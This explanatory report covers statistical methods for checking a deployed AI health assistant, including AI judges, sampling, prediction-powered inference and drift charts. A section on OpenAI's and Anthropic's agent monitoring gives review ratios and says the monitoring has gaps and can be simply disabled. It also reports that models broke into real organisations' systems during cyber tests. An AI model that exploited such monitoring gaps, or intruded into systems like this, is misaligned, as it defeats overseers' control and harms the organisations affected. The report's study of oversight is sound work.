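There is some evidence that a deployed system's scores can vary with language. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, put 27 questions to a digital receptionist at a financial institution in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. An automated judge gave the answers an average of 23.15 out of 24, but its scores for 14 of the questions differed between languages, in one case by nine points. The receptionist may have answered worse in one language, or the judge may have scored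 it more harshly, and only human labels could show which. The judge also rated some low-scoring answers "excellent", a contradiction that an exact rule could have caught. This was a small pilot by one author at the company concerned, who used the judge only to pick out cases for human review.

Anyone comparing two versions of a judge should look at both error rates. Fox and colleagues added an instruction about completeness to a judge's prompt and ran it on medical texts labelled by physicians. The catch rate rose from 88% to 97%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 53% to 73%. The judge was flagging more texts, but it was no better at telling good texts from bad ones.

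Reviewers should also read the judge's reasons. In a study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, an AI judge and clinicians sometimes agreed that an answer was incomplete, but they rarely named the same omission. A clinician who receives such a flag might look for the wrong problem, find nothing and approve the draft.

Validation also weakens if the team chooses versions of the assistant by the judge's scores. The chosen version may make more of the errors that the judge misses, so its scores can rise while its advice gets worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend testing such changes on separate cases, with assessors who can't see the judge's scores.

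### Estimating the error rate from flags

The share of drafts that a check flags is a poor estimate of the error rate. In the example, the check for dangerous errors flags about 2% of drafts, which is 100 times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction, introduced earlier for human reviewers, also applies here. With a flagged share of 2.0156%, a false-alarm rate of 2% and a catch rate of 80%, it gives (2.0156 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. This matches the true rate, but only because the example assumes that the service knows both rates exactly. If the service believed that the false-alarm rate was 1.9%, it would estimate 148 dangerous drafts a month, about seven times the true number. If it believed the rate was 2.1%, its estimate would be negative.

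The correction is useless for errors this rare. Measuring a 2% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require labels for about 75,000 harmless drafts. Even then, the number of false flags would vary by chance from month to month, typically by up to 87 in either direction, which is far more than the 16 dangerous drafts the check catches.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different scientific peer reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Whenever the model matched less than 3.2% of pairs, correcting for false alarms gave a negative estimate, which the researchers set to zero. For a rare and dangerous error, a zero of this kind would mean only that the check could not establish whether the error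 occurred.

The correction works better for ordinary errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the catch rate and false-alarm rate as well as in the flagged share. By its formula, labels for 3,000 random drafts would let the service estimate its 2% rate of ordinary errors to within about 0.7 percentage points. However, counting the errors in those 3,000 drafts gives a margin of 0.5 points, so the correction would make the estimate less precise. Methods that combine the labels and the flags can do better than either. The correction is mainly useful for applying old labels to new drafts, when labeling thousands every month would be too expensive.

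Reusing labels is safe only if the check's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of wrong outputs changes, provided the judge's verdicts depend only on whether the output is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this condition fails, in which the same judge was much better at grading one model's answers to biology questions than another's. Applying one set of the judge's error rates to both models made the better model appear worse with high confidence.

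This could easily happen in the patient service. Suppose a new version of the assistant reduces ordinary errors from 3% to 2%, but its style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%. An analyst who still used the old false-alarm rate would calculate that errors had risen to 4.5%. The service should therefore collect new labels for each version before comparing versions.

Fiedler recommends looking at Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, any mistake in the numerator becomes much larger. In the biology test, one judge had a J of only 0.09 on one model's answers, which is close to guessing. No formula can correct for a check that flags nothing, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a flagged share of zero gives no information about how many errors the gate missed.

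### How well AI judges agree with specialists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two AI responses to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 compared the same pairs of responses. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and the psychologists 60%, while the experts agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Telling the model to act as an expert raised its agreement by four points in each field.

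The experts' and GPT-4's reasons differed more than the agreement percentages suggest. GPT-4 often overlooked harmful advice that the experts objected to, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, while the experts preferred short ones that a patient could follow. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these agreement rates are probably a poor guide to current models.

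AI judges can still overlook harm, however. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of software that supports decisions about children's care. AI judges agreed with physicians when rating answers on a safety scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. Results from Fox and colleagues in August 2026 also suggest that more recent models still do poorly on omissions, at least when they answer without reasoning first. Newer models with more time to reason may do better, but the health service can find out only by testing the model it plans to use.

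### Errors that models share

A judge model is most useful if it detects the errors that the assistant makes. If both models have learned the same false claim about a drug, the assistant will write it and the judge will approve it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also found that using one model's answers as the answer key for the others inflated the scores of weaker models, whose mistakes often matched the key.

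In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

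Both studies used exam-style questions and predate current models. Two papers from 2026 found the same pattern in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o (also an old model by now), Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* asked 15 small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities and found correlations of about 0.65. These results make it unwise to assume that a judge and an assistant will err independently, though they don't show how often a judge with the patient's record in front of it would repeat the assistant's mistake.

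Using a judge from another company may not help much. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on another. The study of small models found no clear difference between models of the same family and the rest.

Adding more judges has the same limitation. If three judges each catch 80% of dangerous drafts and err independently, a majority vote catches 90%, but if they all miss the same drafts, the vote still catches 80% and costs three times as much. In the paediatric evaluation, panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge. The service may gain more from giving the judge information the assistant lacked, such as the patient's current prescriptions, or from adding a rule that doesn't depend on a language model.

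### When automated checks are enough

An automated check is adequate on its own when the criterion is precise, the organisation has validated the catch rate on current outputs, and it can tolerate the errors that the check misses. For example, suppose 500 drafts a month contain a wrong clinic address, and a comparison with the directory catches 98% of them. Most of the remaining ten will cause only a phone call, and a false alarm does little harm if the software inserts the address from the directory.

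A rule that checks for a dose limit is just as precise, but the service can't tolerate its misses. The rule can't parse "a couple of tablets whenever it hurts", which could poison someone, so it is worth having but a clinician still needs to look for what it misses. Even a validated catch rate of 80% for dangerous errors would let four drafts through each month, at an average cost of $200,000. The best judges that Fox and colleagues tested would miss more than half of the omissions in clinical advice.

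## Using automated results to direct human review

Once the automated checks have run, the patient service has a flag or a score for each of the month's 100,000 drafts, and enough clinician time to read perhaps 1,000 of them. Reading only flagged drafts would find the most errors, while reading drafts at random would give an unbiased estimate of the error rate. The service can get some of both benefits by sampling different groups of drafts at different rates, then correcting for those differences when it estimates the overall error rate.

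### Sampling some groups more heavily

Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. Before drawing a sample, the service divides the drafts into groups called *strata* and sets a sampling rate for each. One stratum might hold drafts with a high risk score, and another might hold messages about chest pain or a change of medication, where an error would do the most harm. Others might cover conversations in which the patient complained, or messages in languages where the judge performed poorly in validation. Each draft must belong to exactly one stratum, so the service needs a rule for drafts that fit several, such as assigning them to the one with the heaviest review.

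Every stratum needs some random review, including the one where nobody expects problems. If staff never select a certain kind of draft for review, they cannot estimate its error rate later.

Heavier review makes the sample unrepresentative on purpose, so the service has to weight the results. A draft's weight is the inverse of its chance of selection. If staff select 1 in 10 drafts from a stratum, each draft they label counts ten times. The estimated number of errors in the month is

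Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the labelled drafts, yᵢ is 1 if draft i contains an error and 0 if it is sound, and πᵢ is the draft's chance of selection. A faulty draft with a 1 in 10 chance of selection adds 10 to the total one time in ten and nothing otherwise. On average it therefore adds 1, which is correct. Meta and YouTube use the same principle when they sample risky content more heavily to measure prevalence.

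Staff have to record each draft's chance of selection when they draw it. If a nurse picks out a draft because it looks odd, its chance of selection is unknown, so the service should correct any error in it but leave it out of the estimate. If staff read every draft that led to a complaint, each of those drafts has a selection chance of 1 and counts once in the estimate.

### A worked case with two strata

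The earlier check for ordinary errors flagged 3,560 drafts, 1,600 of which contained an error, and passed 96,440, 400 of which contained an error. The service knows how many drafts are in each stratum but not how many contain an error. Suppose clinicians label 500 random drafts from each stratum.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts in the month | 3,560 | 96,440 |
| Drafts labelled | 500 | 500 |
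| Weight of each label | 7.12 | 192.88 |
| Errors found | 225 | 2 |
| Estimated errors in the stratum | 1,602 | 386 |

The estimates add up to 1,988 errors, or 1.99% of drafts, which is close to the true 2%. Someone who forgot the weights would divide 227 errors by 1,000 drafts and report 22.7%.

The margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 drafts drawn at random from the whole month. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged stratum, where the estimate depends on only two errors, so the service could reduce the margin by moving labels there. A standard rule, *Neyman allocation*, divides the labels in proportion to each stratum's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate. Under this rule, about 220 labels go to flagged drafts and 780 to unflagged ones, and the margin falls to 0.5 points. A simple random sample would need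 about 3,000 labels to reach the same margin, so the service saves about $8,000 a month. However, it has to guess the two error rates in advance to set the split.

This split is the best one for measuring errors, but it finds few of them because most of the labels go to drafts that are almost all sound. Clinicians would find only about 100 faulty drafts, while 1,000 labels on flagged drafts alone would find about 450. If the service reads all 3,560 flagged drafts anyway in order to correct them, it will already know the number of errors in that stratum and can use its whole sampling budget on the unflagged drafts.

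Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. If clinicians wrongly marked 1% of the sound drafts in the unflagged sample as errors, they would add about five false errors. Each would count as 193 errors, so the estimated error rate would rise by almost one percentage point. A second clinician could re-read every apparent error in the unflagged sample for about $30.

### Errors in the unflagged drafts

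Labels from both strata can also be used to estimate the check's catch rate, which in the worked case is 1,602 / (1,602 + 386), or 81%. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 54% to 97%, because the sample contained only two of the missed errors. Sampling 3,000 unflagged drafts instead of 500 would narrow the interval to about 70% to 89%, which is precise enough for many decisions about ordinary errors.

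The catch rate for dangerous errors is much harder to measure. Suppose clinicians read all 2,016 drafts that the other check flagged and find 16 dangerous ones. The check's catch rate is 80% if it missed four others, but 10% if it missed 144. The flagged drafts would be the same in both cases, so clinicians can measure the check's precision by reading them, but not its catch rate.

In the example, four dangerous drafts remain among about 98,000 unflagged ones. If clinicians read a random share s of the unflagged drafts, the chance that they miss all four is roughly (1 − s)⁴. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which makes s about 53%. Clinicians would have to read nearly 52,000 drafts, at a cost of more than $200,000, and would still have only a vague idea of how many dangerous drafts there were.

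A sample of 3,000 unflagged drafts costs $12,000 and has a 12% chance of containing a dangerous one. If clinicians find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 98 dangerous drafts among all the unflagged ones, so the check's catch rate could be as low as 14%. If they find one, it counts as 33, which raises the estimated total of dangerous drafts from 16 to 49. The method is unbiased, but neither result helps a manager much.

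Risk scores can reduce the number of drafts clinicians have to review to find missed errors. If three of the four missed drafts were among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged drafts, clinicians could find them for $20,000, compared with an average of $150,000 for three missed errors. However, reviewing the highest-scoring drafts is the same as lowering the check's threshold, and the service can't know beforehand that the missed drafts have high scores. For errors this rare, adding known errors to the stream of drafts is usually the only affordable way to measure a catch rate.

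Some organisations compare one automated check with another instead. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for harm straight after replying. On one model, it identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% excludes harmful conversations that the classifier missed, so it doesn't show what share of all harmful conversations Claude catches. If the classifier finds 80% of them, Claude could be catching anywhere from 62% to 82%. The figure would be near the lower end if both tend to miss the same conversations, as AI models often do.

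### Prediction-powered inference

A judge's verdicts on all the drafts can also improve an estimate from a simple random sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a few reliable labels with many predictions, and demonstrates it on data from fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology.

Let θ be the true error rate and J the share of all drafts that the judge marks as wrong. The true rate can be written as

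θ = J + (θ − J)

The service already has J, because the judge has read everything. The difference θ − J is the average, over all drafts, of the human label minus the judge's verdict, with 1 for wrong and 0 for sound. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of that average, so

estimate = judge's rate on all drafts + (human rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge marks 3.0% of all drafts as wrong, and clinicians label a random 1,000.

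| | Judge: wrong | Judge: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician: wrong** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Clinician: sound** | 17 | 963 | 980 |
| **Total** | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

The difference is +1 for each of the eight drafts that only the clinicians marked as having an error, −1 for each of the 17 that only the judge marked, and 0 for the rest. The differences average −9/1,000, or −0.9 percentage points, so the estimate is 3.0% − 0.9% = 2.1%.

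The corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge. The clinicians' labels alone give an error rate of 2.0% with a margin of 0.87 percentage points, while the corrected estimate has a margin of 0.98 points. The corrected estimate's margin is wider because it depends on the number of drafts on which the judge and the clinicians disagree, and there are 25 disagreements but only 20 errors. As a rough guide, the plain correction helps only when there are fewer disagreements than errors.

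Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all drafts − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's results. In the example, the judge marked 2.9% of the sample but 3.0% of the whole month's drafts, so the sample contained slightly too few drafts that the judge marks and probably slightly too few errors. The weight λ determines how much to raise the estimate to correct for this.

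The best weight is approximately the covariance of the human labels and the judge's verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. For yes-or-no labels, the covariance is the share of drafts that both marked wrong minus the product of the two separate shares:

λ ≈ (0.012 − 0.020 × 0.029) / (0.029 × 0.971) ≈ 0.41

The paper's full formula calculates the variance from all the drafts and includes a small correction for sample size. It gives 0.39, and the estimate is 2.0% + 0.04% = 2.04% either way.

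| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' labels alone | 2.0% | 0.87 points |
| Plain correction | 2.1% | 0.98 points |
| Tuned correction | 2.04% | 0.76 points |

The tuned version is as precise as about 1,300 labels without a judge. The 300 labels it saves would have cost $1,200, but running the judge on every draft costs $1,000, so the service would have little reason to run a judge for this purpose alone. If the judge is already running to find errors, the extra precision adds almost no cost.

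In theory, with a large enough sample, the tuned method is never less precise than using the labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested it in simulations, adding different amounts of noise to the true values to imitate good and bad predictions. The tuned method beat both the plain method and the labels alone at moderate noise levels. It did about as well as the plain method when there was little noise, and about as well as the labels alone when there was a lot.

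The method requires clinicians' labels for a random sample of the drafts that the estimate describes, but it does not require a good judge. It also assumes those labels are correct. If clinicians miss a fifth of the errors, the estimate will be about a fifth too low, however accurate the judge is.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the labelled data. Suppose a team rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the clinicians on these 1,000 drafts. The judge will then disagree with clinicians less often in the sample than in the rest of the month's drafts, and the correction will be too small. The team needs separate drafts for improving the judge.

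The new labels measure the judge's current bias directly, so this method, unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, does not assume that the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same as last month. Its disadvantage is that it requires new labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an alternative that includes the judge's two error rates in the estimation itself, with an extension for judges whose accuracy varies by kind of output. This could suit the patient service, whose judge did much worse on non-English messages.

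### How many labels a judge can save

A more accurate judge can replace more human labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting for its bias can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

The limit is easiest to see when every output is either right or wrong and people correctly label a random sample. A judge that gives at least as many wrong verdicts as the assistant makes errors is then no more accurate than the assistant. Suppose the assistant makes 20 errors in 1,000 drafts and the judge gives 20 wrong verdicts. The judge is most useful if it catches all 20 errors and wrongly flags 20 sound drafts. Even then, half of its flags are false, and 1,000 labels with the tuned method are worth about 1,960 without a judge. If some of the wrong verdicts are missed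 errors instead, the gain is smaller. In the worked example, the judge gave 25 wrong verdicts and the assistant made 20 errors, so the limit applies. The gain there was 30%, well below the limit.

A much better judge is not subject to the limit. If one caught 95% of ordinary errors and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sound drafts, 1,000 labels would be as informative as about 10,000 without the judge. A judge with access to the patient's prescriptions could conceivably reach that accuracy on errors about medication. Such a judge is harder to find when the assistant already runs on one of the best models available, which is when an organisation is most likely to want help with evaluation.

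The limit also assumes that people label drafts at random, and an organisation can do better by choosing which drafts to label. In the two-stratum case, the check was wrong more often than the assistant, yet 1,000 labels with the best split between strata gave as precise an estimate as about 3,000 random labels would have given without the check. Drawing the 1,000 labels at random and applying the tuned correction afterwards would have matched only about 1,500. If the service has a check's results before the clinicians begin, it should therefore use them to choose the sample.

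Neither approach makes the estimated rate of dangerous errors much more precise. Only 0.8% of the drafts flagged by the check for these errors contain one, so its flags are only weakly related to the errors. With the tuned correction, 1,000 labels from a random sample would give an estimate about as precise as 1,006 labels without it. In practice, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no dangerous drafts, so the service couldn't calculate the weight.

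### Reviewing what a system is unsure about

An AI system can also state how confident it is in each answer, so that people can start by checking the answers it is least sure of. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much review this might save in financial services. The study covered six kinds of document work, such as extracting terms from fund documents, screening names against a list and reconciling account balances. Four models did each kind of work in three set-ups, with three repeats, producing 5,093 scored answers.

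In the plain set-up, the model just did the task. In the next, it also had to cite a source passage, state its confidence and decline to answer if the document didn't support an answer. The most elaborate set-up added a second pass in which the model re-read and corrected its work. Ahuja used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold below which a person would check the answer, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of answers after review. Ahuja then applied the threshold to the other half.

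| Set-up | Share of answers needing review | Configurations within the 1% limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| With citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With a second pass as well | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Asking for citations and confidence therefore roughly halved review, but three of the 20 configurations went over the error limit. The paper describes the set-up with a second pass as the only one that failed to hold the limit, but that set-up held it in 16 of 20 configurations, which is practically the same as 17. With so few configurations, the true success rate behind 17 out of 20 could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

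The 100% figure follows largely from the method. A plain model gives no confidence level with its answers, so reviewers can't tell which to check first, and the study counts all of them as needing review. But every model extracted the fund terms perfectly in every set-up, so a firm that had checked a random sample of that work could reasonably have decided to review much less.

Stated confidence was also a fairly weak guide to errors. Ahuja measured how often a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. Chance alone would give 50%, and the average was 63% for the set-up with citations and confidence. For summaries of real company filings it was only 52%, so reviewers who started with the least confident claims would have done little better than picking at random. Much of the other material was synthetic and cleaner than real documents, which probably made the tasks easier.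 Ahuja acknowledges that the sample is modest and reports that one answer key was wrong. The study is useful as a first measurement, but another firm shouldn't assume it can skip half its own reviews.

The 1% limit would be useless for dangerous errors in the patient service, because only 0.02% of drafts are dangerous even without review. The assistant is probably confident in some of those drafts. It is safer to use stated confidence as one more way to define strata, and have clinicians read most of the low-confidence drafts and a random share of the others.

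### Review volumes at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies now run so many agents internally that people can read only a tiny share of their work. OpenAI and Anthropic use AI monitors to search the agents' trajectories for signs of harmful or unwanted behaviour, and people review a small selection of what the monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers figures from the companies' own publications and argues for stronger disclosure rules.

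By one calculation, OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding trajectories for review, or 10 to 100 in every million. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million overall. The two Anthropic figures come from different company documents, so they may not cover exactly the same monitors.

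*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a blog summary of one of those documents, says that a second automated stage filters out false positives before the 50 or so transcripts reach the company's researchers. It adds that the monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic also checks agents' actions before they happen. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company screened more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, which would be over 21,000.

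At these ratios, the companies depend almost entirely on their automated stages to find bad behaviour. If the monitor or the filter discards a serious case, a person is very unlikely to see it. The losses also build up from one stage to the next. If the monitor, the filter and the human reviewer each catch 80% of the serious cases that reach them, the whole process catches about 51%.

The ratios do not show the actual catch rate. A company would review few transcripts if its agents rarely misbehaved and its filter correctly removed false alarms, but also if the filter removed real cases. A small percentage is not necessarily a sign of poor monitoring either. Fifty random transcripts a week would add up to 2,600 in a year, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often a behaviour occurs if it appears in 2% of transcripts. But the 50 that Anthropic's researchers read can't be used to estimate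 a rate for all transcripts, because the filter selected them as the most worth reading.

Reviewing a small random sample would make the figures more informative. Suppose Anthropic's researchers also read 50 random transcripts a week from those the filter had discarded. If they found nothing serious in the first week, up to about 6% of the discarded transcripts, or 6,000, could still be serious cases. After a year without finding any, the upper limit would be about 115 a week. Reading 50 unflagged transcripts a week would be much less informative, because there are at least 50 million of them each week. Even after a year without finding a serious case, the limit would be more than 50,000 a week. The published figures don't show whether either company does random checks like these.

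A search can also fail because it leaves out some of the records, so no monitor or reviewer ever sees them. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases where its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found all four known incidents again. That is mildly reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the staff who designed the wider search already knew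 what the four looked like.

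## Detecting a change over time

Suppose clinicians find ordinary errors in 2% of October's drafts and 3% of November's. The rise may be due to chance. If it is real, the assistant may have become worse, or the patients' questions, the correct answers or the scoring may have changed. Each of these causes needs a different response.

### What can change

*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its behaviour or in the relation between them. The error rate that a service measures can move for four reasons:

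- The inputs change. In winter, more patients write about flu.
- The system changes. The supplier updates the language model, or someone edits its instructions.
- The world changes, so a different answer is now correct. A clinic moves, for example.
- The scoring changes. The AI judge gets a new version, or reviewers become stricter.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines three statistical terms for these changes. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. In *label shift*, some answers become more common, but the cases behind each answer look the same as before, as when flu spreads but its symptoms don't change. In *concept drift*, the correct answer for the same input changes, for instance after a new medical guideline.

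A shift in inputs can raise or lower the overall error rate. Suppose questions about flu jabs grow from 10% of messages to 30%. If the assistant makes ordinary errors in 0.5% of those replies and 2.2% of the rest, its overall error rate falls from 2% to 1.7%. If questions about medication grew from 10% to 20% instead, with errors in 8% of those replies and 1.3% of the rest, the rate would rise from 2% to 2.6%. In both cases the assistant handles each kind of question as well as it did before, which the service would see if it calculated a separate error rate for each kind.

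Errors can also rise while the inputs stay the same. After a clinic moves, patients ask the same question and the assistant gives the same address, which is now wrong. Software that compares this month's messages with last month's would not detect the error. These comparisons are still worth running because they need no labels, but an alarm is only a reason to label more drafts of the kind that has become common.

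### Control charts

Factories have used *control charts* since the 1920s to tell real changes from chance. The service first estimates its normal error rate, p, from a period when nothing seemed wrong. Each week it labels n random drafts and plots the share that contain an error. It investigates any week above an upper limit of

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a normal rate of 2% and 400 drafts a week, the limit is 4.1%. The service therefore investigates if it finds 17 or more errors. The equivalent lower limit would be below zero, so a sample this small can't show an improvement.

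If nothing has changed, each week has about a 1 in 300 chance of a false alarm. But if the true rate rises to 3%, only about one week in ten will contain the 17 errors needed to trigger an alarm, so the service will take ten weeks on average to detect the change. The baseline also has to be right. If the normal rate is really 2.5%, the chart will give a false alarm about once every 40 weeks.

### Cumulative-sum charts

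A control chart treats each week separately, so it is slow to detect a small rise that lasts. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up the excess errors from week to week. The service chooses a reference value k about halfway between the number of errors it normally expects (8 in 400) and the number it wants to detect (12, if the rate rises to 3%). It then updates a running total S each week:

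S = max(0, previous S + errors − k)

The total never falls below zero, so a run of good weeks can't offset a later rise. The service investigates when S reaches a threshold h. Here is an invented example with k = 10 and h = 10, in which the true rate rises from 2% to 3% at the start of week 5.

| Week | Errors in 400 drafts | Errors − 10 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
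| 3 | 11 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | +1 | 4 |
| 7 | 14 | +4 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| 9 | 13 | +3 | 10 (alarm) |

No week had more than 14 errors, so the control chart would not have signalled a change. The total was last at zero in week 4, which suggests that the rise began soon afterwards. Staff can check what the service or its suppliers changed around that time.

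| True error rate | Average wait for an alarm, control chart | Average wait for an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (false alarm) | about 300 weeks | about 365 weeks |
| 3% | 10 weeks | just over 5 weeks |
| 4% | just over 2 weeks | just over 2 weeks |

The CUSUM takes about half as long to detect the small rise and raises slightly fewer false alarms. It has no advantage for a doubling, which is large enough to show up in a single week. A lower h would detect changes sooner but raise more false alarms.

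### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary statistical test run once at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a manager runs one on a new sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. With weekly tests it is 93%. Dashboards make the problem worse because they can repeat the test whenever a new result arrives.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often monitoring an AI judge produces false alarms, using simulated streams of 1,200 outputs. After every fifth output, the judge re-scored an item that people had already labelled, and a test at the 5% level compared its recent scores with its earlier ones. Li calls this kind of test the industry default. When the judge did not change, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. When the judge did change, the test raised an alarm before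 the change in 16 of 60 streams on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A *sequential test* lets the service check the results after every label without increasing the risk of a false alarm. One version works like a series of bets. An analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and, with each new draft, bets that the error rate has risen above 2%. If the draft contains an error, the money doubles. If the draft is sound, the analyst multiplies the money by 0.96/0.98, a loss of about 2%.

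At a true error rate of 2%, this bet is fair, because 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. At a lower rate, it loses money on average. A theorem called *Ville's inequality* shows that a series of fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the service raises an alarm only at $20, its risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if it checks the balance after every draft indefinitely.

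After 400 drafts, the analyst has about 8 cents if there were eight errors and about $24 if there were 16. The bet is designed to detect the higher error rate, and $24 is enough to raise an alarm.

This simple version is slow to detect a rise in the rate after a long quiet period. Ten normal weeks would reduce the dollar to a tiny fraction of a cent, and the analyst would have to win back the loss. One solution is to top the money up to $1 whenever it falls below that. The result is essentially a CUSUM, which reacts quickly but will eventually give a false alarm. Li's method instead uses earlier results to set the size of each bet, which limits the losses while nothing seems wrong. It gave false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams on which the ordinary test had failed badly.

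### How many labels it takes to detect a change

To compare two months, the service needs enough labels from each. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real), the number per month is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after the change.

| Change to detect | Labels needed each month | Monthly cost |
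|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, 2% to 4% | about 1,140 | $4,560 |
| Ordinary errors, 2% to 3% | about 3,820 | $15,280 |
| Ordinary errors, 2% to 2.5% | about 13,800 | $55,200 |
| Dangerous errors, 1 in 5,000 to 2 in 5,000 | about 118,000 | $472,000 |

Detecting a doubling of ordinary errors is practical, but reliably detecting a doubling of dangerous errors would take more drafts than the assistant writes. Even if clinicians read all 100,000 drafts in both months and made no mistakes, the test would detect the doubling of dangerous errors only about 73% of the time, because counts as small as 20 and 40 vary a lot by chance.

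The service can get a more practical warning from its automated check. Clinicians already read the 2,000 or so drafts that the check flags each month, and normally confirm about 16 of them as dangerous. A control chart for this count would have an upper limit of 28 (16 plus three times its square root). If dangerous errors doubled and the check still caught 80% of them, clinicians would confirm about 32 a month, and the count would exceed the limit in nearly three months out of four. However, the count would not rise if the new errors were of a kind the check misses, and it could rise because the check had improved.

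Dolin and colleagues propose ways to use fewer labels. An organisation would first compare old and new inputs, which needs no labels. If they differed, it would test whether performance had fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance. The tolerance is useful because a large enough sample will show a statistically significant change that is too small to matter. The organisation would then look for the groups of patients most affected. Instead of labelling at random throughout, it would label the cases likely to be most informative. But a service that tested performance only after the inputs had shifted would never notice the clinic that moved, so it also needs some regular labelling.

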